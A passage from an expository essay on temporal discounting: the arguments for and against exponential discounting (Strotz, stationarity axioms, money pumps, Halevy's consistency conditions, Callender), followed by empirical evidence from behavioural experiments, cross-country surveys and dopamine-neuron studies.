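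Callender traces the change to a result by the economist Robert Strotz. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Strotz imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period and chooses the plan that seems best today. He asked whether this person would still follow the plan when they reconsidered it later, if everything had turned out as expected.

Suppose a woman has $190,000 to spend over three years, and her utility in each year is the logarithm of what she spends. Her weights for this year, next year and the year after are 1, 0.5 and 0.4. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so she plans to spend $100,000, then $50,000, then $40,000. A year later she has $90,000 left. The second year is now the present and has a weight of 1, while the third has a weight of 0.5. She now prefers to spend $60,000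 and $30,000, so she abandons her plan. With exponential weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, she would have planned to spend twice as much in the second year as in the third, and a year later she would still have wanted to.

Strotz proved that only a constant discount rate rules out such revisions. On her best plan, an extra dollar adds the same discounted utility at every date, because otherwise she could gain by moving a dollar from one date to another. How she divides her money between two neighbouring dates therefore depends on the ratio of their discount weights. As time passes, both dates get closer, and her original division remains the best only if this ratio stays the same. So the weight must fall by the same proportion with each additional period of delay.

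Strotz called this the "harmony case", and pointed out that he had given no reason why anyone should discount this way. He also saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose plans conflict with her later wishes, as long as she takes the conflict into account. She might bind her later self, for example by putting $40,000 where she can't touch it until the third year, or choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out. Strotz thought someone who did neither would typically become a spendthrift.

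In our example, she spends the same amounts even if she plans around the revision. Whatever she leaves for the last two years, her later self will spend two-thirds of it in the second year, and she still does best to spend $100,000 now. She therefore spends $100,000, $60,000 and $30,000, the same as a woman who gave the three years fixed weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 and never changed her mind. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give general conditions under which people with and without foresight end up with the same plan, and an unchanging utility function represents it. They note that this can make a person less vulnerable to exploitation.

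### From stationarity to the exponential

Economists later derived exponential discounting from axioms, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived expected utility. The crucial axiom is stationarity, which means that postponing two options by the same amount doesn't change how a person ranks them at a given moment.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, applied stationarity to endless sequences of consumption. In his version, which *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out in symbols, if two sequences have the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else forward by one leaves their ranking unchanged. Under a further postulate, the ranking of first-period outcomes doesn't depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later outcomes doesn't depend on the first period. Koopmans showed that his postulates imply impatience, at least for broad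 classes of sequences, rather than assuming it. The discounted sum shows roughly why. If each period counts δ times as much as the one before, an endless sequence with the same utility u in every period is worth u + δu + δ²u + …, and this total is finite only if δ is less than 1.

Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) give five axioms for preferences over single dated rewards. The first four provide a well-behaved utility function, and the fifth is stationarity. We can derive the exponential form in a few steps if we already know that a person values a reward x after a delay t at D(t)u(x).

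Suppose she is indifferent between x after a delay t and a better reward y after a delay t + s. Then D(t)u(x) = D(t + s)u(y), so

D(t + s)/D(t) = u(x)/u(y).

By stationarity, she remains indifferent however long we postpone both rewards. The right-hand side doesn't contain t, so the ratio on the left must be the same for every t. When t is 0 the ratio equals D(s), because D(0) = 1. Therefore

D(t + s) = D(t)D(s).

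If δ = D(1), the equation gives D(2) = δ², D(3) = δ³, and so on. It also gives D(½)D(½) = δ, so D(½) is the square root of δ, and the same reasoning gives D(t) = δᵗ for every other fraction t. Any irrational delay t lies between fractions as close to it as we like, and since D is decreasing, D(t) lies between the values of D at those fractions. So D(t) = δᵗ for every t, which is exp(−rt) with r = −ln δ.

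Stationarity therefore yields the same formula Samuelson had picked for convenience. This result gives us a reason to discount exponentially only if we have a reason to have stationary preferences.

### Charging for both switches

The usual reason given is that anyone who doesn't discount exponentially can be exploited. Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount and discounts hyperbolically, with D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t), where t is in days. She can choose either $50 on day 30 or $100 on day 40.

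- On day 0, the $50 is worth 50/7 ≈ 7.1 to her and the $100 is worth 100/9 ≈ 11.1, so she prefers to wait for the $100.
- On day 30, the $50 is worth 50 and the $100 is worth 100/3 ≈ 33.3, so she prefers the $50.

Her preference changes on day 25, when each reward is worth 25.

Suppose she starts with a right to the $50 on day 30. On day 0 a trader offers to exchange it for the $100 on day 40, for a fee of $3. The exchange is worth about $4 to her, so she accepts. On day 30 he offers her $50 immediately in exchange for the $100, for a fee of $10. This is worth almost $17 to her, so she accepts again. She now has the same $50 on day 30 that she would have had without trading, but she has paid him $13 in fees.

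This trick, like the standard money pump against the academic with three contracts, works only if she doesn't look ahead. But a trader can also profit if she does. Suppose she starts with a right to the $100, and he tells her on day 0 that he will come back on day 30 and offer her $50 for it. She knows that she will accept. He then offers to stay away if she pays him $3 now. If she pays, she keeps the right to the $100, which leaves her with a value of 11.1 − 3 = 8.1. If she refuses, she will end up with the $50, worth 7.1. So she pays to bind her later self, as Strotz suggested she might, even though she could have kept the $100 for free by refusing both offers.

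Neither trick works on an exponential discounter. Whichever day she compares them, the $100 is worth 2exp(−10r) times as much to her as the $50. This ratio is more than 1 if r is below about 6.9% a day, so she always prefers the $100 below that rate and the $50 above it. She may pay once to get the reward she prefers, but she will never pay to reverse the exchange.

Callender doubts that this makes the hyperbolic discounter irrational. To exploit her, a trader has to know that she will change her mind and at what prices, and few of us meet such a trader. Gustafsson's answer, that a person's rationality can't depend on whom she happens to meet, applies here too. Callender also observes that a hyperbolic schedule can follow an exponential one very closely. If one person's weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and another's are 1, 0.5 and 0.24, they may never face a choice on which they differ. And a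 constant rate guarantees only that an exponential discounter keeps to her plans, even foolish ones. If her rate is high enough, she can spend her whole fortune in a weekend and regret it afterwards.

### The missing condition

The argument has a more serious gap. On day 0, the woman prefers $50 immediately to $100 in ten days, but she also prefers $100 on day 40 to $50 on day 30. These preferences violate stationarity, but she holds both on the same day, so she hasn't yet changed her mind. The trader profits only if she later applies the same schedule counting from day 30 instead of day 0.

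Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the conditions involved. Write (x, a) for a reward x on date a, and ≽ₙ for her ranking as judged on date n. For any rewards x and y, any dates a and b that haven't passed, and any shift of k days:

- Stationarity: (x, a) ≽ₙ (y, b) exactly when (x, a + k) ≽ₙ (y, b + k). We move the rewards but not the date of judgment.
- Time consistency: (x, a) ≽ₙ (y, b) exactly when (x, a) ≽ₙ₊ₖ (y, b). We move the date of judgment but not the rewards.
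- Time invariance: (x, a) ≽ₙ (y, b) exactly when (x, a + k) ≽ₙ₊ₖ (y, b + k). We move both.

Any two of these imply the third, because moving both is the same as moving the rewards and then moving the date of judgment. The proof takes one line for each pair:

- Given invariance and stationarity, (x, a) ≽ₙ (y, b) exactly when (x, a + k) ≽ₙ₊ₖ (y, b + k), which holds exactly when (x, a) ≽ₙ₊ₖ (y, b). This is time consistency.
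- Given stationarity and consistency, (x, a) ≽ₙ (y, b) exactly when (x, a + k) ≽ₙ (y, b + k), which holds exactly when (x, a + k) ≽ₙ₊ₖ (y, b + k). This is time invariance.
- Given invariance and consistency, (x, a) ≽ₙ (y, b) exactly when (x, a + k) ≽ₙ₊ₖ (y, b + k), which holds exactly when (x, a + k) ≽ₙ (y, b + k). This is stationarity.

So a person who violates stationarity must also violate consistency or invariance, but it could be either one. Halevy notes that most of the literature had assumed invariance without saying so. Under that assumption, stationarity and consistency are equivalent, so economists could treat a violation of one as a violation of the other.

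Suppose the woman still prefers the $100 when day 30 arrives. She is time consistent because she has kept to her ranking. The trader can sell her the $100 on day 0, but she won't pay to give it up, and she has no reason to pay him to stay away. She does violate invariance, because on day 30 she waits ten days for an extra $50, which she wouldn't have done on day 0.

She can do this without willpower or loyalty to a plan if her weights are attached to calendar dates instead of delays. Suppose a dollar on day 30 always counts for 1/7 as much as a dollar on day 0, and a dollar on day 40 for 1/9 as much. On day 0 her schedule looks the same as the hyperbolic one. But on day 30 a dollar on day 40 is worth (1/9)/(1/7) = 7/9 of an immediate dollar, so the $100 is worth about $78 to her and she waits for it.

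Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that this distinction matters far more than the shape of the curve. He imagines planning for his eight-year-old daughter in 2008, using a rate of 10% for each year up to 2015 and 5% after that, because he expects her to become more patient. The rate changes, but in 2014 he will still want to discount the year from 2015 to 2016 at 5%. He would be inconsistent only if he always applied 10% to the next seven years, whatever the current year was. Strotz also considered it crucial that the weight depends on the distance from the present. His theorem therefore shows that the exponential is the only consistent schedule among those based on delay. It does not show that every consistent person discounts at a constant rate.

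In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) argue that a group's preferences can't be stationary unless one member dictates them, but can still be time consistent if the group gives up invariance. Suppose one partner in a couple gives each year half the weight of the year before, and the other gives it nine-tenths. Their average weights for the first three years are 1, 0.7 and 0.53, so their joint discount rate falls over time. They will revise their plans if they take a fresh average every year, but not if they keep the weights they first gave each date. Keeping those weights, however, means the impatient partner's wishes count for less each year.

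### Is stationarity attractive in itself?

Breaking stationarity doesn't have to lose a person money, and stationarity has little intuitive appeal as a requirement of rationality. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she would like one today. She also knows that she will drink wine in nine days, so she would prefer not to have any in ten days. Postponing the choice by ten days therefore reverses her preference, which violates stationarity. But she and her later self agree about what she should drink on each day, so no trader can profit from her.

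This example also raises a difficulty for how we stated the conditions. The woman seems to violate invariance, since she prefers wine today to no wine today, and in ten days she won't. Her tastes haven't changed, but the comparison leaves out what she drank the day before. Halevy says he doesn't assume separability between periods, but the essay replies that comparing single dated rewards assumes it implicitly. If we instead let her rank whole histories, including the past, and restate invariance to match, invariance and consistency no longer imply stationarity. The essay seems right about this, so the argument for exponential discounting depends on separability, which was already the least plausible part of the discounted utility model.

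### Deriving it from neutrality

If stationarity isn't compelling by itself, its defenders need to support it with premises that are. Callender (2023) offers some in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, although he doubts them himself. He starts from temporal neutrality, the view that it doesn't matter in itself when a good comes in someone's life. He points out that "when" could mean two things.

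"When a good occurs" could mean whether it is past, present or future. If this doesn't matter, a person's ranking of dated rewards shouldn't change merely because time has passed, which is called time consistency. "When" could also mean the calendar date. If this doesn't matter, her ranking shouldn't change if she and the rewards are all moved by the same amount of time, which is called time invariance. Someone who is neutral in both ways therefore has stationary preferences, and given Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms, she discounts exponentially.

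The derivation is valid, but it is an awkward way to defend a positive discount rate. The philosophers who made neutrality respectable, such as Henry Sidgwick, thought that a person should care as much about next year as about the next minute. They would have set the rate at zero, which counts as exponential because exp(0) = 1. Callender says that his argument only permits a zero rate, and that a stricter kind of neutrality would require one. Someone who discounts at 5% a year has to explain why the order of two rewards matters when neither the date nor the distance from the present is supposed to matter. Whether to discount at all is a separate question, but someone who rejects neutrality in order to discount can't simply use neutrality to justify an exponential schedule.

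Callender also objects to both premises. Consistency requires a person's preferences to stay the same over time, but people change. If a man told us he had bought a bright orange car because he had wanted one ten years ago, we would find him strange rather than rational.

One reply is that only a person's ultimate preferences need to stay the same. Someone who used to like coffee ice cream and now likes chocolate has always wanted whichever flavour they would enjoy most. Callender answers that we can always find some unchanging preference of this kind, so no experiment could show that someone lacked one. It seems better to say that consistency is required only while a person's tastes are stable. This is a real restriction, but the woman who paid $13 for nothing hadn't changed her tastes in any ordinary sense, since she wanted money throughout and only the date was different.

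Invariance looks even less plausible, because dates matter to people. Strotz wanted champagne on his birthday, not a week later. Defenders of neutrality reply that he cared about the birthday and not the date, and that neutrality applies only to pure time preference, which is what remains after we remove every other reason for caring when something happens. Callender thinks almost nothing would remain, because we age, our abilities change predictably, and we know we will die. Someone to whom none of this applied would be so unlike us that we could learn little from her discount rate about what ours should be.

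He compares time with space. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump because of the smell, the noise and the roads. Nobody thinks they should discount the dump by a constant proportion per mile, or calls them irrational if they don't.

The philosopher Katie Steele has a better reply, which Callender says he likes. We can put everything that depends on the calendar into the utility function, and use the discount function only for distance from the present. Champagne on a birthday then has a higher utility than champagne on another day. The value on date n of a reward x on date t becomes exp(−r(t − n))u(x, t). As n increases, every value grows by the same factor, so a person's ranking of dated rewards never changes.

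Steele's proposal keeps the exponential form by letting utility vary with the date. But as we saw earlier, we can then swap one discount rate for another by adjusting the utilities. Calling someone an exponential discounter therefore means little more than that she is time consistent.

A defender could also limit the claim to cases where the ideal conditions nearly hold. Callender gives the example of setting an alarm clock. By the morning you will be much the same person, you will still want your salary, and eight hours of ageing will have made no difference, so if you switch the alarm off at seven, you have probably defeated your own purposes. He accepts that the exponential standard applies in such cases but suspects they are rare. He adds that psychologists can't use the standard to call their subjects irrational without ruling out every other reason they might have had for preferring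 one date to another.

### When tastes change but the schedule doesn't

Many of these difficulties arise because the standard model keeps tastes fixed. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks how much of the argument still holds if tastes change. He is mainly thinking of public institutions, which often keep the same discount schedule when officials change, but his model also covers a single person whose tastes change. At each date she evaluates the whole future with her current utility function, but the weight she gives to each delay stays the same.

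Webb separates a person's discount schedule from their tastes by comparing periods of time. Suppose a woman likes opera better than football and can go to only one of them in any year. She can choose opera for either the single year starting one year from now or the two years starting two years from now, and she will go to football the rest of the time. If her yearly weights are D(t) = 1/(1 + t), the single year has a weight of ½ = 0.5, and the two years have a total weight of ⅓ + ¼ ≈ 0.58. She gains the same utility from each year of opera, so the size of the gain doesn't affect the comparison, and she chooses the two years.

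A year later, she now prefers football. We ask her the same question about the same calendar years, but with football as the treat and opera as the routine. The single year starts at once and has a weight of 1, while the two years have a weight of ½ + ⅓ ≈ 0.83, so she chooses the single year. Her discount schedule alone causes this reversal, because we adjusted the question to her new tastes. With a constant rate of 25% a year, the two years would have had 1.44 times the weight of the single year both times, and she would have chosen them.

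Webb proves three results about such comparisons, given some basic conditions on her preferences:

- She applies the same schedule at every date, whatever happens to her tastes, exactly when her comparisons don't change if we move both the stretches of time and the date of judgment by the same amount. He calls this time tradeoff invariance.
- Her schedule also has a constant rate exactly when her comparisons of fixed calendar stretches don't change as time passes. He calls this time tradeoff consistency.
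- If she applies the same schedule at every date, her tastes stay the same exactly when her preferences satisfy time invariance in full.

The United States government recommends a constant discount rate of 2% a year for evaluating public projects, which satisfies both of Webb's conditions on stretches of time. The British government uses 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that. This schedule satisfies time tradeoff invariance but not time tradeoff consistency.

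Webb has therefore shown that exponential discounting doesn't require unchanging tastes. But he doesn't give a reason to accept time tradeoff consistency, and the threat of exploitation is a weaker reason when tastes can change. The woman in his model doesn't anticipate that her tastes will change. Webb compares her to a politician who governs as if he will hold power forever. Even if she discounts at a constant rate, she might pay to swap next year's football tickets for opera tickets, then pay again to swap them back once she prefers football.

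## How do people in fact discount the future?

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Frederick and colleagues convert these answers into annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Someone who discounts exponentially, and values money in proportion to its amount, would have the same rate at every delay.

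These figures are averages over the whole delay, so they understate how sharply the rate fell. The answers imply a rate of 345% a year for the first month, 100% a year for the next eleven months, and less than 8% a year for the nine years after that.

Hyperbolic discounting predicts this pattern, along with the preference reversals from the previous section. Frederick and colleagues cite several experiments in which people and pigeons switched to the smaller reward when both rewards were closer. They also report that hyperbolic formulas fit such data better than exponential ones.

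Many economists use a simpler formula, the present-bias model, which gives successive periods the weights

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of everything after the present by the same proportion. If β is 1, the model is exponential. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the β-δ model in 1968 to study how much one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson applied it to saving in the 1990s.

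Suppose a woman's β is 0.8, and her δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it over a few weeks. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $88 to her, so she prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $80 to her and $110 in 31 days is worth $88, so she would rather wait for the $110. She discounts at a constant rate between any two future dates, and is extra impatient only when comparing now with later.

Falling rates may also have another cause. Daniel Read asked people about a delay of 24 months and about the same delay split into three eight-month periods. The rates for the three periods were about equal, so his subjects were no more impatient about the near future than about the later one. But their discounting over the three periods added up to more than their discounting over the full 24 months. No discount function can produce this result, because the weights for the parts should multiply to give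 the weight for the whole. Read called this subadditive discounting. It makes rates seem to fall whenever an experimenter compares a short delay with a long one, as Thaler did.

Frederick and colleagues also compared average discount rates across studies. The rates were lower in studies with longer delays, but this relationship disappeared when they excluded studies with average delays of a year or less. People may therefore depart from a constant discount rate mostly within the first year.

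### More than one rate

The discounted utility model applies the same discount function to every outcome, but people seem to discount some outcomes much faster than others. Thaler's subjects were indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 now and $350 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. These answers imply annual discount rates of 139%, 34% and 29%.

Thaler asked about more than one set of delays, which is why the one-year answer for $15 is $60 here rather than $50. *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the medians for this set as $30 in three months, $60 in a year and $100 in three years. The discount rate falls with delay here too, but the median answer was $100 for three years in one set and for ten years in the other. People may have chosen round numbers that rose steadily through the questions, without thinking hard about the length of each delay.

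People also discount losses less than gains. When Thaler asked people how much they would pay to settle a traffic fine later instead of now, their answers implied much lower discount rates than the answers to his questions about prizes. In many other studies, a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss immediately, which implies a discount rate of zero or less.

How much people discount the same delay also depends on whether the choice is presented as speeding up a reward or postponing it. In an experiment by George Loewenstein, people who expected to wait a year for a video recorder would pay $54 on average to have it immediately, while those who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year.

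When people choose between sequences of outcomes, they often seem not to discount at all. Gretchen Chapman asked people to choose between headaches that lessened over time and headaches that worsened, with the same total pain. Someone who discounts should want the worst pain last, but 82% to 92% preferred the headaches that lessened, whether they lasted an hour or twenty years.

Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested separability directly. They asked people to choose between two plans for their next five Saturday nights. Both plans had one dinner at a fancy French restaurant, on either the first Saturday or the third, and the rest at home. 89% chose the third Saturday and 11% chose the first. When both plans also had a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, 49% chose to have the French dinner on the first. If total utility is a sum over periods, a dinner that appears in both plans can't affect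 the choice between them. But people wanted to space out their treats, and the lobster dinner made the third Saturday less attractive.

Unsurprisingly, attempts to measure a single discount rate have disagreed. The estimates that Frederick and colleagues collected range from −6% a year to infinity, and the range did not narrow over more than two decades of research.

Some of this variation comes from how the question is asked. When Frederick and Read asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a rate of about 15% a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, which implies about 2%.

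People also discount at high rates when they make real financial choices, not just when they answer questionnaires. When the United States military reduced its numbers, it offered more than 60,000 people a choice between a lump sum and annual payments. The annual payments were worth more at any discount rate below about 17.5%, and the interest rate at the time was 7%. Over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel still took the lump sum.

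### A survey of 61 countries

Most of the early experiments used students or other small groups in rich countries. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, put similar questions to 13,629 people in 61 countries. They first offered a choice between about a tenth of an average monthly household income now and 10% more than that in a year ($500 or $550 for Americans). They then raised or lowered the later sum to find roughly how large it had to be for each person to wait, and used the result to test for five departures from the standard model.

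54% of people showed at least one departure, and 33% showed more than one. The most common was discounting gains more than losses, which 40% did. About 14% became more patient when the sums were ten times larger, and 11% showed subadditive discounting. Between 14% and 40% were present-biased, meaning they preferred $500 now to $550 in a year but $550 in two years to $500 in one.

These figures don't imply that the other 46% discount exponentially. A person's answers show that her discount rate falls over time only if it drops from above the offered rate to below it. If her rate is 200% for the first year and 100% for the second, she takes the earlier $500 both times and appears consistent. Ruggeri and colleagues found fewer departures in countries with high inflation, and suggest that people in worse financial circumstances may look more consistent because they keep choosing the sooner gain.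 On the other hand, some of the 54% may have answered carelessly, since the survey was short and nobody's payment depended on their choices.

The departures appeared in every country, and people differed much more within countries than between them. Differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in people's overall discounting, and for 2% to 8% of the variation in each departure. People discounted more in countries with more inequality, and they discounted gains much more where inflation was extreme. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that preferring money now is rational when it may soon be worth much less. But the discount function in the model applies to utility, so discounting money more because of inflation need not mean discounting utility more.

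### Money and effort

Interest rates, like inflation, may make people's choices about money poor evidence of how much they prefer earlier utility. Suppose a woman can save and borrow at 5% a year, and is offered either $100 now or $110 in a year. However impatient she is, she should take the $110, because if she wants to spend money now, she can borrow almost $105 and repay the loan out of the $110. But if she owes money on a credit card at 20%, she should take the $100 however patient she is, because paying off $100 of debt now saves her $120 next year.

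If everyone took into account that they could save or borrow at market interest rates, experiments would find discount rates close to those rates. They usually find much higher ones. Some people take the earlier money because they urgently need cash and can't borrow. But as Frederick and colleagues point out, this can't explain why someone with several thousand dollars in a savings account at 4% would take $100 today over $150 in a year. Many people seem to ignore what they could do with the money when they choose.

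People may prefer immediate money because they don't fully trust a promise of later payment. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people 100 florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the 100. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, 39% chose the 100. This suggests that immediate money is attractive partly because it is certain. The result resembles the common-ratio effect, in which a certain prize loses much of its appeal once both prizes are uncertain.

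If a second $100 adds less utility than the first, someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $200 in a year discounts dollars by half but utility by less than half. Chapman estimated people's utility for money separately and found that they discounted utility much less than dollars. Discount rates for large and small sums also differed much less when measured in utility.

Andreoni and Sprenger's *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* introduced a method for measuring discounting and curvature together. A person divides a budget between an earlier and a later date, rather than choosing between two payments, and any money she moves to the later date earns interest. If her utility were proportional to money, she would put everything on one date. The experimenter infers the curvature from how far she spreads the money as the interest rate changes. To estimate β, the experimenter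 compares how she divides the budget when the earlier date is today and when both dates are in the future.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, mainly according to whether the reward was money or something else. Researchers seem to have been somewhat more likely to report estimates that showed present bias, and correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

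*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) is the best-known comparison of present bias about work and about money. People divided tedious computer tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. Interest rates shouldn't affect these choices, because people can't earn interest on effort. People showed considerably more present bias in these choices than in a companion experiment with money, where there was very little.

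This could mean that people are present-biased about utility, and that choices over money hide it. But experiments with money may also hide present bias because experimenters often delay the "immediate" payment slightly, to make it as convenient as the later one. *How Soon is Now?* points out that someone who cares especially about the present may already treat such a payment as being in the future. It tested this with 494 people in Kenya by paying some immediately after the session and others at the end of the business day. Imai and colleagues found that the length of this delay influences the estimates in studies of money.

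### Asking the same people twice

In most of these experiments, people answer questions on a single day about several pairs of dates. The experiments can therefore test stationarity, the condition that postponing both rewards equally doesn't change their ranking. As we saw in the previous section, someone can violate stationarity and still keep to her plans, so these experiments don't show that anyone changes her mind.

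Halevy tested this by questioning the same people twice. In the first session, they chose between a smaller reward and a larger one a little later, first with the smaller reward available immediately and then with both rewards delayed by some weeks. When the delayed smaller reward became immediate, they chose between that pair again. Comparing the two choices from the first session tests stationarity, comparing the two choices about the same dates tests time consistency, and comparing the choices from each session in which the smaller reward was immediate tests time invariance.

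At least half of Halevy's subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the subjects who were inconsistent did have stationary preferences. If we take "at least half" as exactly half, a group of 200 people would divide up like this:

| | Stationary | Not stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Time consistent | 75 | 25 |
| Not time consistent | 50 | 50 |

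Of the 200 people, 100 violate time consistency and 75 violate stationarity. At least 75 violate time invariance, because anyone who satisfies exactly one of the other two conditions must violate this one.

From the first session alone, an experimenter would classify 75 people as present-biased, although 25 of them would keep to their plans. The experimenter would also miss 50 of the 100 people who later changed their minds. A single session is therefore a poor way to identify people who will change their minds, and present bias explains at most half of the changes.

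Wendy Janssens, Berber Kramer and Lisette Swart tested all three conditions in rural Nigeria for *Be Patient When Measuring Hyperbolic Discounting* (2017). They argue that we should attribute hyperbolic discounting to someone only if she violates both stationarity and time consistency, since either violation alone could come from a discount rate that changes with her circumstances. For example, a farmer who is short of cash until next month's harvest might take a small sum today over a larger one in two weeks, but plan to wait the extra two weeks if both sums come after the harvest. Her preferences violate stationarity because she needs cash now, but she will still be willing to wait once the harvest is in, so she is time consistent.

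### Exponential parts and a hyperbolic whole

Non-exponential discounting can also arise when every part of a process is exponential, as it did for the couple in the previous section who averaged their weights. Suppose now that one person discounts at 1% a year and another at 10%, and we average the weights they give to each date:

D(t) = ½exp(−0.01t) + ½exp(−0.1t).

At a delay of one year the average weight is 0.947, which corresponds to a constant rate of 5.4% a year. At ten years it is 0.636, or 4.5% a year, and at a hundred years it is 0.184, or 1.7% a year. The joint rate falls because the impatient person's weight shrinks faster. At a hundred years that weight is close to zero, so almost all of the average comes from the patient person.

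Averaging the discount weights of a large group may therefore produce a falling discount rate even if every member discounts exponentially. This can't explain Thaler's results, however, because he reported medians. If everyone had their own constant rate and answered all three questions, the person with the median rate would give the median answer each time, so the medians would follow an exponential too. Mixing could explain his results only if each person mixed several discount rates.

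The biologist Peter Sozou described one in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998). Suppose a person discounts a later reward only because something may destroy it first. If this happens at a constant known rate λ per day, called the hazard rate, the reward survives t days with probability exp(−λt), and she discounts exponentially. But suppose she doesn't know λ. She thinks low values more likely than high ones, with an exponential probability density (1/k)exp(−λ/k), whose average is k. The probability that the reward survives is then the average of exp(−λt) over every possible λ:

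D(t) = ∫ (1/k)exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ exp(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ,

where λ runs from 0 to infinity. The last integral equals 1/(1/k + t), so

D(t) = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The reason is the same as for the two people. If the reward is still there after a long delay, the hazard rate is probably low, so waiting slightly longer adds little risk of losing it.

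The same reasoning implies that she won't change her mind. If s days pass and nothing has happened to the reward, she should lower her estimate of the hazard rate. Her probability density for λ becomes proportional to exp(−λ(1/k + s)), which is still exponential but has a mean of k/(1 + ks). Suppose k = 0.2 and she faces the earlier choice between $50 on day 30 and $100 on day 40. On day 0 she prefers the $100. By day 30 the mean has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.029, so she gives a reward ten days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.29), or about 0.78, and still waits for the $100. So we can't predict whether someone will change their mind from their choices on day 0 alone, even if those choices fit a hyperbola perfectly.

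### Dopamine neurons

Some evidence suggests that animals' brains discount future rewards with a mixture of exponentials. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward, firing more when an animal learns that the future is better than it expected. In the standard account, which neuroscientists borrowed from reinforcement learning in computer science, a prediction is a sum of future rewards discounted exponentially at one rate.

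In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) asked whether all dopamine neurons discount future rewards at the same rate. They trained eight mice to associate each of four odours with a different delay before water arrived (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). They then analysed how strongly 50 of these neurons responded to each odour. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others' responses declined gradually as the delay grew.

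An exponential curve fitted the individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. Their discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away keeps 43% of its value for a neuron with a factor of 0.8, but only 1% for one with a factor of 0.3. An earlier study had concluded that single neurons discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues suspect that this was a mistake caused by including unexpected rewards with no delay, which tend to produce unusually large responses.

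They also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. The discount factors they estimated in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that a neuron's discount factor is partly a stable property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, discounted future rewards over different lengths of time.

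Masset and colleagues propose that animals discount roughly hyperbolically because their brains combine many exponentials. This is possible, but their experiment on mice doesn't establish it. The mice's own discounting, measured by how they licked before a reward, did not correlate with the discount factors of their neurons. The delays were also less than ten seconds, whereas Thaler's were up to ten years.

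An animal with many discount rates may still not be committed to one way of discounting. Masset and colleagues show that a learner with several rates can work out when a reward will arrive as well as how large it is. Suppose one neuron has a discount factor of 0.9 per second and another has 0.5, and a reward of 10 is two seconds away. The first gives it a value of 8.1 and the second a value of 2.5. From the first value alone, we couldn't tell this reward from a reward of 9 one second away. But the ratio between the two values is 3.24, which is (0.9/0.5)², so the delay must be two seconds and the reward 10. Once the brain has this information, it can in principle apply any discount function, including an exponential one. The neurons' discount factors may therefore describe how a mouse keeps track of when rewards will arrive rather than how much it values future rewards.

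### How large is the error?

We can measure how badly a single exponential fits people's falling discount rates, whatever causes them to fall. The table compares Thaler's median answers with the predictions of four formulas, assuming people value money in proportion to its amount. We choose each formula's parameters to match at least one of his medians.

| | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
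| Thaler's medians | $20 | $50 | $100 |
| Exponential, matching one year | $17 | $50 | $2.5 million |
| Exponential, matching ten years | $15 | $18 | $100 |
| Present bias, matching one month and one year | $20 | $50 | $400,000 |
| Hyperbolic, matching one year | $18 | $50 | $365 |

An exponential that matches the one-year answer is about $3 too low at one month and 25,000 times too high at ten years. If we match the ten-year answer instead, the rate is far too low for the first year. The present-bias model doesn't fit either, because it allows only one drop in the rate and Thaler's rates kept falling. The hyperbolic formula fits much better with a single number to adjust, although it is still wrong by a factor of almost four at ten years.

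Thaler's questions are a severe test of exponential discounting, since they involve small sums and delays that differ by a factor of 120. The error is much smaller when the rates are moderate and we stay close to the delay at which we measured them. For example, if we average the weights of the two people who discount at 1% and 10%, choices about the coming year give a joint rate of 5.4%. An exponential with that rate gives a weight that is only 2% too low at five years and 8% too low at ten, but 29% too low at twenty. At a hundred years, the weight is about a fortieth of what it should be.

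## What does a constant discount rate imply about the distant future?

Because a constant discount rate compounds, its effect can be small over a few years but enormous over centuries. At 5% a year, a benefit one year from now counts for about 95% as much as the same benefit today. A benefit 100 years from now counts for less than 1% as much, and one 500 years from now counts for about one part in 39 billion.

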